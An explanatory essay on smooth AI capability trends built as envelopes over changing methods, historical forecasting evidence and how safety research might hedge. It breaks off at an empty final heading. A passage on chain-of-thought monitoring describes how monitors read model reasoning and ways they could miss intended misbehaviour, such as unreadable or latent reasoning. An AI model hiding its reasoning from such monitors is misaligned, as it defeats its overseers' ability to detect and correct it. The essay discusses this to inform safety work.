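# Smooth AI capability trends, the changes of method inside them, and how to hedge safety research

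## Trends, methods and the question for safety research

A performance trend records how well a technology does a fixed job, measured repeatedly over years or decades. The trend can look smooth even when engineers have switched to a completely different method, because the measurements continue as before. Artificial intelligence has such trends in tests of translation, mathematics and programming, where scores have climbed for years. AI safety researchers have a particular reason to ask which methods produced these gains, because they study current systems and cannot infer from a rising score whether developers will build the next system the same way.

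### Measures and methods

Machine translation shows the difference between a measure and a method. Researchers often score translation programs with BLEU, which compares a program's output with human translations and gives up to 100 points for matching words and phrases. Because BLEU scores only the finished text, researchers can compare a program that follows hand-written grammar rules with one that uses a neural network without knowing how either works. The rules and the network are methods, or ways of getting performance, which developers can replace while the measure stays the same.

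A single method often improves along an S-curve. Progress is slow while its inventors work out the basics, speeds up as more people and money come in, and levels off near a ceiling. The frontier is the best performance any method has achieved by a given date. By definition it never falls, and it can keep rising after individual methods level off if better ones arrive in time. Forecasters call the line along the tops of successive S-curves an envelope curve.

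Many charts of progress use a log scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that doubles every year makes a straight line on such a chart. The early part of an S-curve is also very nearly straight, because growth there is close to a constant percentage. Someone who sees only that part cannot tell how far away the ceiling is.

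### From the LSTM to reasoning models

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units called neurons. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets an example wrong, so the network's abilities come from data rather than written instructions. A network's architecture is the way its units are connected. Most of the leading general-purpose systems now share one architecture, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts.

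Before the transformer, researchers usually used the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, for language. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced it in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). An LSTM reads a text one item at a time and carries a memory forward, with switches called gates that control what the memory keeps and what it drops. Earlier networks of the same family tended to lose information from far back in a sequence. On artificial data, the LSTM solved problems with long delays that none of those networks had solved. Google released an LSTM translation system in 2016, and in 2017 Facebook was making about 4.5 billion translations a day with LSTMs.

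That same year Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). An LSTM processes one word at a time, so a text of *n* words takes *n* steps in sequence. The transformer uses a calculation called attention to relate every word directly to every other, and the number of sequential steps stays the same however long the text is. Chips that do many calculations at once can therefore train it much faster. On a standard English-to-German test, Google's LSTM system had scored 24.6 BLEU after about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations of training, and the best earlier score was 26.36, from several networks of another design working together. The smaller of two transformers scored 27.3 with a seventh of the computation used to train Google's system, and the larger scored 28.4 with the same amount as Google's. From English to French, the smaller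 transformer did worse than Google's system (38.1 against 39.92), after about a fortieth of the training computation. The larger one scored 41.8 and was the only system to beat the earlier results on both tests.

Large language models are neural networks, nearly always transformers. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback bases the rewards on people's preferences among answers.

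A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. The text it writes while doing so is called its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) presented one of the first reasoning models, o1. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer, and OpenAI noted that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on pre-training. OpenAI used AIME because two older mathematics tests no longer separated the best models. Scores on any test with a maximum mark may level off even if the method is still producing better models.

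The LSTM and the transformer are different architectures, while the reasoning models kept the transformer and changed the training. Both steps count as changes of method here, and the number of such changes depends on how finely one divides AI's history. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), lists six landmarks or clusters of landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, for handling AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work, defines the "current paradigm" much more broadly, by its reliance on growing computation and data, on learning and search to turn these into ability,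 and on algorithms that make better use of both. The LSTM, the transformer and o1 all seem to fit that definition, so a change of method can be much smaller than a change of paradigm.

A "failed method", finally, is one that stopped improving or that another method overtook, however useful it was. The LSTM is a failed method in this sense, though it was one of the most successful inventions in the field. Researchers were still improving it when the transformer arrived, as Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged. OpenAI used LSTMs to beat people at the video game Dota 2 in 2018, DeepMind used them for StarCraft II in 2019, and Hochreiter has since led work on a modernised version. When a rival overtakes a method that is still improving, there is no plateau to warn people.

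### What safety researchers do

AI safety research tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them or the systems act against their developers' intentions. Much of this research tests behaviour by giving a system tasks or hostile prompts and recording what it does. Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and activations (the numbers its neurons produce while it handles an input) to explain how it reaches an answer. With reasoning models, researchers can also read the chain of thought. Developers also shape behaviour through training, by rewarding the conduct they want. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an overview of the field's research programmes, separates "black-box" work, which deals with behaviour, from "white-box" work, which uses a system's internals.

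Much of this assumes that AI systems are neural networks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that the mainstream techniques it reviews either train a network's weights or control its activations while it runs. These techniques would not work on a system without weights or activations. Most attempts to build systems that are safe by design, by contrast, avoid neural networks or depart far from the standard way of training them.

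Safety research has also moved closer to the dominant method. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers by subject and found that agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems in general, fell from 17.6% of them in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The combined share of work on attacking and constraining models, which covers robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling, rose from 18% to 60%. The paper connects the shift with the field's turn toward large language models. These shares do not show how many people changed subjects, and a subject's share can shrink while its literature grows.

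Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest example of a safety tool that depends on a method. A transformer writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, and a later layer's results can reach an earlier layer only through the text, when the model reads back a token it has written. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), adding that people can usually follow the text because pre-training on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use ordinary language. An automated monitor can then scan the text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but it can miss some because a harmless-looking chain may leave out reasoning that took place in the activations.

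Monitoring a model's written reasoning could stop working in several ways. More reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from readable English, and training that directly rewards acceptable-looking reasoning might make the text a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. Researchers have also begun to explore architectures that reason at length in internal numbers rather than words. Such a model could match or beat present models on every capability test while leaving a monitor little or nothing to read.

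A change of method can also add safety tools. When OpenAI announced o1, it described the model's chain of thought as an opportunity for monitoring. Earlier language models would also write out steps when asked, but Korbak and colleagues point out that this text was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of their output, which limited how far anyone could trust it. Behavioural tests are much less sensitive to changes of method. To find out whether a system can break into a computer, researchers can let it try on a machine set up for the purpose, whatever the system's architecture.

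### The argument in four premises

The case for preparing for a change of method runs as follows.

1. Long-running trends in technical capability are envelopes over many methods.
2. The trend in AI capability is an envelope of this kind.
3. Safety results attach to methods, not to the trend.
4. Developers can replace a method with little warning.

Safety researchers should hedge by putting some effort into work that is useful mainly if the expected method is not the one that matters.

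Premise 1 is about technology in general. It would be false if most long trends came from engineers refining a single method, or if trends usually broke where methods changed, with the measure stalling for years after an old method levelled off or jumping when a new one came in. The premise matters because AI's own record is short and other technologies have longer ones. It is only evidence for premise 2, since AI progress could be an envelope even if most technologies' progress were not.

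For AI, the main rival explanation is scale. Google DeepMind attributes long-run progress to large increases in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency. If computation and data produced nearly all of this progress, and a single architecture absorbed them, the trend since 2017 would be the rising part of a single S-curve, and premise 2 would be false for the period that matters most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides some evidence for both sides. Earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and from more data and computation in initial training, while those since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Premise 2 would also fail if the apparent single line were really two or more lines with different slopes, one for each kind of model.

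Whether safety results are tied to methods depends on transfer, the share of a result's value that survives when developers replace the method it came from. Premise 3 would be false if most results had high transfer, which is plausible. For example, a scheme in which one AI system helps people judge another's answers may need only that developers can train by reward, and the details of the network might hardly matter. Google DeepMind says that if a new paradigm displaces the current one, many of its plans "will no longer be appropriate" and it would have to fundamentally reconsider its approach. It is less worried that the current paradigm will stall, because the dangers its plans address would then recede as well.

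Premise 4 depends on the time between the first public sign that a method could take over and its arrival in the most capable systems. If that is normally many years, safety researchers can wait for the sign before responding, and the premise is false. Alexander counts five years from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of them went into scaling up, which a new method would not have to repeat. Google DeepMind doubts that a replacement is near. Its reasons are that the current paradigm has a head start in expertise and capital, that investors have little reason to fund alternatives while it keeps producing results, and that the company saw no mature competitor in 2025.

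Google DeepMind separately assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that capability will not jump far while computation and research effort grow steadily. On an envelope, capability can satisfy this assumption throughout, even as new methods repeatedly replace old ones. Evidence that AI progress is smooth therefore does not count against premise 4 unless it also shows that the methods stayed the same.

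The conclusion follows from the four premises only if work done now for an unknown method would be worth the effort. Google DeepMind considers it infeasible to plan against severe risks without a basic picture of how developers will build AI, and concentrates on measures that developers could add to current systems at any point. In the same document, it still recommends some investment in slower bets, including agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods, which apply mathematical proof to the behaviour of software.

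## Envelope curves: how methods that level off produce a steady trend

The idea that long trends are envelopes over many methods (premise 1) comes from technological forecasting, which grew quickly in the 1960s, at first mostly in military and aerospace planning. Forecasters who fitted an S-curve to the best existing engine predicted that progress would soon stop. Progress often continued because engineers had switched to another kind of engine. Forecasters used envelope curves to predict performance without knowing what the next method would be.

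### The forecasters' version

In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace advisory group, Hetman names two assumptions behind extending an envelope into the future. The first is that technical development has a kind of inertia, and the second is that the newest and most efficient system takes over before engineers have exhausted the old one. In many published examples the envelope was a straight line on a log scale, though Hetman expected it to eventually bend into an S-curve of its own.

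Transport speed was one of the standard examples, and Hetman's plot of it runs from 1750 to 2000. It starts with steam-driven express trains, followed by cars, aircraft with piston engines, jet engines and chemical rockets. The plot also marks the speed of sound and the speeds needed to orbit the Earth (about 7.8 kilometres a second) and to escape from it (about 11.2). It includes a nuclear rocket, an interplanetary spacecraft and an interstellar one. By 1977 engineers had run nuclear rocket engines only on the ground, so part of the curve was a forecast.

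Physicists drew similar charts for particle accelerators, whose energy grew exponentially for decades as one type of machine replaced another. In *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?*, Panofsky (1983) questioned whether the growth on two such charts could last, and for how long.

Robert Ayres, an American physicist and economist who published a textbook on forecasting in 1969, was one of the method's defenders. Looking back in *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) linked that defence to the argument from inertia that the future is more likely to continue past trends than to break with them. In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, Ayres (1987) offered an explanation, based on barriers, for why a single method slows down, which inertia does not explain. A barrier might be a metal that is too weak, a furnace that is not hot enough or a gap in scientific knowledge. When researchers get past one,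 often thanks to an advance in another field, a new area of research opens. Each unit of research yields more at first, because the researchers who enter the area build up shared knowledge, and then less as they use up the best ideas. Progress slows until someone gets past the next barrier.

Ayres's best-documented case is petrol. Before 1913, refiners could only distil it from crude oil, and it made up about a quarter of a typical barrel. In 1913 Burton introduced a process that used heat and pressure to "crack" heavier oils into petrol, which doubled the yield. New cracking processes followed in 1922, 1936 and 1942, improving performance over the previous process by 21.7%, 35.3% and 25.3%, or roughly a doubling in all. Burton's process had cost $92,000 to develop, while the later ones cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million to bring to the point of introduction. These four methods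 in thirty years formed a real envelope, but each cost more than the last, and Ayres records no further improvement in performance after 1942.

### A worked example

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

*f*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e<sup>−*r*(*t* − *m*)</sup>)

Here *K* is the method's ceiling and *m* is its midpoint, the year in which it reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate *r* sets how steep the curve is. At any moment the method is growing at a rate of *r*(1 − *f*/*K*), which is close to *r* when the score is far below the ceiling and close to zero when it is near. For three competing methods A, B and C, the frontier is the maximum of their curves:

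*F*(*t*) = max{*f*<sub>A</sub>(*t*), *f*<sub>B</sub>(*t*), *f*<sub>C</sub>(*t*)}

Taking the maximum of the S-curves makes sense when one method replaces another, as the transformer replaced the LSTM. When a new method builds on an old one, as reasoning training built on the transformer, multiplying the curves may be better.

Suppose methods A, B and C have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 and midpoints in years 10, 20 and 30, and that *r* is 0.8 a year for all three. Measuring the frontier in years 10, 20 and 30 gives 5, 50 and 500, which is a tenfold rise per decade and a straight line on a log scale. The rise per decade is the same whatever the starting year. For example, years 15, 25 and 35 give 9.8, 98 and 982.

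Measuring every five years already spoils the line. The readings from year 10 to year 30 are 5, 9.8, 50, 98 and 500, so the frontier alternately doubles and rises fivefold. Measured every year, it hardly moves for a while and then shoots up:

| Year | Method A | Method B | Frontier | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 2% |
| 16 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 17 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 0.5% |
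| 18 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 69% |
| 19 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 85% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 61% |

B overtakes A around year 17.25, when both score about 10, and by year 20 the frontier is five times as high. The trend is smooth in the ten-year readings, but people living through years 15 to 20 see a stall and then a surge.

The long-run slope depends on the ceilings and the spacing of the midpoints, not on how fast any method grows. Each ceiling is ten times the last and the midpoints are ten years apart, so the frontier rises tenfold every ten years, or about 26% a year on average. A larger *r* would make the steps sharper but leave the average unchanged. A steady long-run trend is therefore poor evidence of how much the current method can still improve. In year 16, for example, the average is still 26% a year, but A has less than 1% of improvement left.

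B's scores give warning that it will catch A. In year 15 B scores only 1.8, less than a fifth of A's score, so anyone who follows only the best result would miss it. But B's score has more than doubled from 0.8 the year before. Extending that growth predicts that B will catch A shortly after year 17, which is almost exactly right. Hetman describes a related technique, substitution analysis, which forecasts how fast a new technology will displace an old one. He says it works only once the displacement has begun and the upturn is visible. Here, anyone who tests B every year can see an upturn at least two years before B catches A. Real scores are noisier than these, and researchers may not bother to keep testing something that does a fifth as well as the best system.

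### What keeps an envelope smooth

The steady trend in this example depends on the numbers chosen. If B arrives five years later, with its midpoint in year 25, the readings for years 10, 20 and 30 become 5, 10 and 500. S-curves don't make new methods arrive at even intervals, so a long straight envelope needs some further explanation, such as steady investment in research or a steady supply of advances from other fields.

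The size of the gaps between ceilings also matters. Ceilings that doubled about every three years would give the same tenfold rise per decade as ceilings that rose tenfold every ten years. With *r* still at 0.8, the frontier would then grow by between about 12% and about 43% over any twelve months, compared with under 1% to almost 100% in the example. Many small changes of method can therefore produce a trend that looks smooth even in yearly data. A few large ones can do so only if each new method takes over well before its predecessor levels off. Hetman assumed such early takeovers, but in the example A has reached 99.7% of its ceiling when B passes it.

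Finally, the new method has to enter the record below the old one. If B's developers kept it secret until year 20, or if nobody could test it until then, the frontier would stay at 10 and then jump to 50 in a day, even though B itself had improved gradually. A method can also enter above the incumbent on one measure and below it on another. In petrol refining, Ayres notes, each new process made markedly better petrol from the start but usually used more labour, capital or energy at first, a penalty that engineers soon removed.

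Even a truly smooth measure can hide an abrupt change in what people can do. Ayres gives the example of furnace temperatures in the nineteenth century. Turning pig iron into steel in bulk takes more than 1,540°C, so increases that look the same size on a temperature chart differed greatly in value. Going from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was worth little because it made no major new product possible. Going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth an enormous amount, and the next 50 degrees were worth much less.

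### Objections to envelope curves

A forecaster who draws the curve after the fact can choose what to put on it. Transport speed looks regular partly because the plot moves from trains to aircraft to rockets, which do very different jobs. For airline passengers, the trend stopped just short of the speed of sound, because turbulence and the power needed rise sharply near that speed. Ayres writes that people had once assumed aircraft would get faster more or less smoothly as engines became more powerful. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, used several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as slower aircraft and lost money despite high fares and large subsidies. Airlines retired it in 2003. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1960 would have been badly wrong about scheduled passenger services, but would have looked prescient if free to count rockets.

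Choosing a ceiling can be just as arbitrary. Another of Hetman's charts extends the speed of American combat aircraft along a logistic curve whose ceiling is orbital velocity, 17,400 miles an hour. No combat aircraft has gone much beyond 2,000. Orbital velocity is a physical limit, but the cost and limited usefulness of higher speeds kept aircraft far below it.

Envelope plots also leave out methods that never reach the frontier. A hypothetical method D starts out just like B but has a ceiling of 5. In year 12, D scores 0.16 and B scores 0.17. By year 20, D has nearly stopped improving, at 4.8, and B is at 50. D never reaches the frontier, so someone who sees only old envelopes gets the impression that promising new methods usually succeed. Methods like D weaken the warning described above. B's rapid growth in year 12 would have been a real signal, but D and perhaps ten other methods would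 have given the same one. By year 15 the two are easier to tell apart, with D at 1.3 and B at 1.8, but only about two years of warning remain.

Whole technologies are also missing from the record. The US National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971) found that even stable or maturing technologies often lacked reliable data over time. The famous envelopes come from fields with good records, which may be the fields where progress was steady enough to be worth recording. Hetman complained that the literature had been using the same examples for a decade and doubted that the method had progressed much. Later forecasters have not tested their curves much either. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) read 327 articles on extrapolating technological trends in full and kept only 25. The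 other 302 failed at least one of three requirements: to describe the technique and the technology, to report how performance was measured and where the data came from, and to check the forecast against data held back from the fitting.

The most serious problem is that no law guarantees a next method. Ayres's partial answer was that barriers come from the laws of nature and the properties of materials, so experts can often see where the next one is and what getting past it would be worth. They may therefore expect a breakthrough that surprises everyone outside the field. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone with the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876, which suggests that the opportunity was plain to people who knew the telegraph.

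But Ayres conceded that the timing is very hard to predict, and his own examples show this. After the hydrogen bomb, most scientists assumed that a fusion power plant would be little harder to build than a fission one, until they discovered instabilities in the hot gas. Ayres also wrote in 1987 that chess computers were still clearly worse than the best players, that their progress had slowed, and that people had stopped predicting when they would catch up. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, ten years later.

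By 2006 Ayres had lost much of his confidence in inertia. He no longer took it for granted that the economy would grow exponentially until 2100, and he called perpetual growth an extrapolation and a "pious hope" rather than a law of nature. Part of his evidence was an envelope that had flattened. The efficiency with which the United States turned fuel into useful work had made its greatest gains before 1970. This makes even a long, straight envelope weaker evidence about the future than the early forecasters hoped, though it does not refute the envelope as a description of the past.

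### Do single methods follow S-curves?

In the envelope explanation, each method also follows an S-curve, but this is a separate and less certain claim. *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) tested it on 14 technologies from four markets: computer memory, display monitors, desktop printers and data transfer. The study tracked performance over time and compared it with the textbook account, in which a new technology starts below the old one, crosses it once and ends above it. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump, rather than follow a single S-curve. The performance curves of some competing technologies crossed more than once, and others never crossed.

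This is a small sample from one area of technology, but it affects how to interpret a plateau. An envelope can rise without S-curves, because the maximum of a set of staircases increases whenever one of them exceeds the previous best. But a flat stretch late in a method's life means the method is nearly finished if it follows an S-curve, while on a staircase it may come just before the next big improvement. Observers who see the leading method stall therefore cannot tell from the stall alone whether to expect the method to improve again or be replaced.

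S-curves have better support in measures of activity. Andersen tested them on patents granted between 1890 and 1990, and *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) cites that work as showing S-curves in 56 groups of technologies. However, patent counts measure inventions, and a field can produce many patents while its performance barely improves. Andersen also remarked that S-curves were widely used but had no dominant theoretical framework.

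The S-curve has not forecast better than much simpler methods. Glavackij and colleagues used it to predict the number of research papers in various technical fields, and compared its forecasts with those of ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own past values and errors. The two were about equally accurate for most technologies, but for a few emerging ones the S-curve's percentage error was about a hundred times as large as ARIMA's. Paper counts don't measure performance, but emerging technologies are where forecasts would be most useful and where the S-curve has the least data.

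Early on, a logistic curve is almost exactly *K*e<sup>*r*(*t* − *m*)</sup>, so a later midpoint can cancel out a higher ceiling. Method B has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 20. In year 15, its score differs by less than 2% from that of a method with a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint at about year 22.9. In year 20, method B scores 50 and the other method scores 91, and eventually the other method scores ten times as high. If the measurements are off by a few per cent, the first fifteen years of data therefore can't determine the ceiling.

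The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) found that standard fitting techniques underestimate the ceiling on average, and that the bias can persist even after 30% of the curve is visible. Estimates of the growth rate and the noise are roughly unbiased, so Wagenvoort uses them to simulate curves, measures how far the usual fit undershoots on those, and corrects the real estimate accordingly. The thesis is about the adoption of technologies such as solar panels and electric cars, but the bias comes from the fitting, so it probably affects performance curves too. If it does, analysts who fit an S-curve to the leading AI method will tend to predict its plateau too early.

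Wagenvoort also compiled 120 histories of technology adoption and found that the typical curve is lopsided, unlike the symmetrical logistic. A forecasting model built on these regularities was well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside its stated ranges about as often as they should. Its middle estimate for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 470.

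## Performance-curve databases: how predictable the aggregate trends are

The early envelope curves were based on a small set of examples, and few forecasters checked their curves against later results. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have since collected records for dozens of technologies and tested forecasts on them. Most of these forecasts extend the trend without using information about the methods behind it.

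### What the databases record

Béla Nagy and collaborators built the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database from research articles, government reports, market research and other published sources. Most of its series give the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used 62 technologies, mainly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data each. A technology qualified if it had at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data and its unit kept the same function throughout.

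Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from 66 technologies, mostly from the same database. None of the 66 is about AI. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) is a public copy of the data, with figures from 1929 to 2013. In another copy, Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies*, the units include dollars per pound for most of the chemicals, dollars per watt of capacity for solar panels and dollars per human-size genome for DNA sequencing. A few series are not in money, including cars (gallons of fuel per mile) and milk (cows per million pounds).

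The MIT data also cover what technologies can do. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, compiled more than a hundred years of data on how well technologies store, transport and transform energy, after doing the same for information. A measure such as information stored per unit of volume applies to both punch cards and optical disks.

Later MIT researchers used a narrower category, the technological domain, which combines a function with the body of knowledge used to carry it out. They had measured about 30 domains. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) then estimated improvement rates for 1,757 domains, which together contain 97% of US patents. The estimates depend on how central a domain's patents are in the patent citation network. They range from 1.9% a year for mechanical skin treatment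 to 228.8% for a kind of network-management software. The fastest domains are mostly software, where researchers have rarely measured performance over time, so their rates are inferences from patents.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every year, later revised to every two years. The generalised version of Moore's law is that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

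*y* = *B*e<sup>−*μt*</sup>

Here *y* is the cost of one unit, *t* is time in years, *B* is a constant and *μ* is the rate of decline. If *μ* is 0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves in about seven years.

Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane production, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on experience instead:

*y* = *Bx*<sup>−*w*</sup>

In this formula *x* is cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−*w*</sup>. Under Moore's law, costs fall at the same rate whatever anyone does, whereas under Wright's law, which people usually interpret as learning by doing, they fall faster if manufacturers produce more.

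Nagy and colleagues compared these two laws and several others by hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to data up to some past year, forecasting costs in later years and checking the forecasts against actual costs. Wright's law did best, and Moore's was close behind. For all five laws in the final comparison, the typical error works out at a factor of about 1.5 ten years ahead and about 3 twenty years ahead. The error grew slightly faster under Moore's law than under Wright's, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Nagy and colleagues dropped a sixth law, which combined time and production, because it forecast badly despite fitting past data well.

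The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production grows at a rate *g*, Moore's law becomes Wright's law with *w* = *μ*/*g*. Suppose the cost falls at a rate of 0.10 a year and cumulative production grows at 0.20. Then *w* is 0.5, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 29%. That doubling takes about three and a half years, and Moore's law also gives a 29% fall over that time. In the Santa Fe data, the measured values of *w* were close to *μ*/*g*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found that when one law forecast too high or too low, the other usually did the same by a similar amount. Technologies with falling production would make the laws easier to tell apart, but the database has few of them.

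Whether Moore's law or Wright's law fits better may also depend on how many designs a series contains. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) studied 28 domains and concluded that Moore's law describes long-term change better when the figures come from various designs. Wright's law may be more relevant to a single design made in one factory. Performance grew exponentially with time in all 28 domains, but fewer than half showed an equally good relationship between performance and the number of patents, a rough measure of research effort.

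### How fast forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond treat the natural logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the log cost falls by *μ* on average, plus or minus a random shock (a *μ* of 0.10 means costs fall by roughly 10% a year). The shocks are permanent, so after a year of unusually fast progress, the next year's change starts from the new, lower cost. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a fixed line, to which costs return after each shock.

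To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the past *m* years and extend it *h* years from the latest cost. Two things can go wrong. First, *h* new shocks will occur. If *σ* is the standard deviation of a single shock, roughly its typical size, they add *hσ*<sup>2</sup> to the expected squared error. Second, the average over *m* years is only an estimate of the true drift, and the mistake grows with every year of the forecast, which adds *h*<sup>2</sup>*σ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*. The typical error is therefore:

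*σ*√(*h* + *h*<sup>2</sup>/*m*)

For a forecast ten years ahead from ten yearly changes, with *σ* at 0.15, the expression under the root is 10 + 10 = 20, so future shocks and the uncertain drift contribute equally. The square root of 20 is about 4.5, which gives an error of 0.67 in logs, or about a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond estimate the same *σ* for solar panels, whose cost fell by about 10% a year. At that rate, the cost after ten years would be 37% of its starting value, with a typical range from 19% to 72%.

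The true range is wider. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using six years of costs at a time to make 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. They attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of fast progress tends to follow another. Allowing for autocorrelation, and for having to estimate *σ* from few data, raises the error in the example from a factor of 2 to roughly 2.7. The strength of the autocorrelation is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond chose the value that best matched their forecast errors, but averaging the separate estimates for each technology gives a much lower value.

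Applying the simple formula to some of their other estimates, again with ten years of past changes and a ten-year forecast, gives very different results:

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Noise (*σ*) | Predicted ten-year fall | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.2-fold | factor of 1.1 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2-fold | factor of 1.4 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | factor of 2 |
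| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 150-fold | factor of 3 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | factor of 5 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | factor of 40 |

The forecast for aluminium is of little use because the error is larger than the predicted change. For transistors, even a threefold error leaves no doubt that the cost will fall enormously. Technologies that improve faster also tend to have noisier trends, though Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance. A forecaster can therefore be sure that a very fast-improving technology will get much cheaper and still be wrong by a large factor about its cost in ten years.

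Some of the 53 trends changed slope. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but the forecast errors they measured include the breaks' effects, and the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Errors also shrank as the forecasts used more years of past data, up to the 16 years tested. If rates of progress had changed often, the older data would have helped less. Beyond about eleven years ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few series are long enough to test this.

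The technologies were selected with hindsight, which makes these results look somewhat better than they would have to a forecaster at the time. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the original 66 because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement. These included petrol, whose cost barely changed, and crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Nuclear and solar power emerged at about the same time, and for several decades expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. The error formula applies to technologies that turned out to improve, so a forecaster can't use it to predict whether a new one will.

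*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025), a chapter for a Santa Fe volume on the economy, brings together a decade of this work on performance curves. The works on AI it cites include a survey of AI researchers about the future, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and two studies of language models as forecasters. None of these four is a record of AI performance.

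### Faster than exponential

Even Moore's law's constant percentage rate of improvement may not hold over a century or more. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed Koh and Magee's information technology data, which consist of six measures of storage, transmission and computing speed. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Each series contains only record-breaking results, so it is an envelope by construction. The computing series runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

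All six trends grew faster than an exponential, so their doubling times became shorter. A formula of the form *C*/(*T* − *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *C*, *T* and *k* are constants, fitted well. It reaches infinity in year *T*, which is physically impossible, so such growth would have to slow eventually. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted about as well. On a log scale, they form a straight line that suddenly becomes steeper.

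The smooth formula implies that progress accelerated gradually across all the changes of method, while the broken line implies that something changed at a particular time. The economist William Nordhaus saw a major break of this kind in computing speed around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues could not reject either description. They did not treat their own break points as technological revolutions, and they passed on a warning that anyone who chooses the segments by eye can tell almost any story. If more than a century of data cannot separate gradual acceleration from a sudden change of slope, a few years of data on a newer technology are unlikely to do so.

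### What a predictable trend shows about methods

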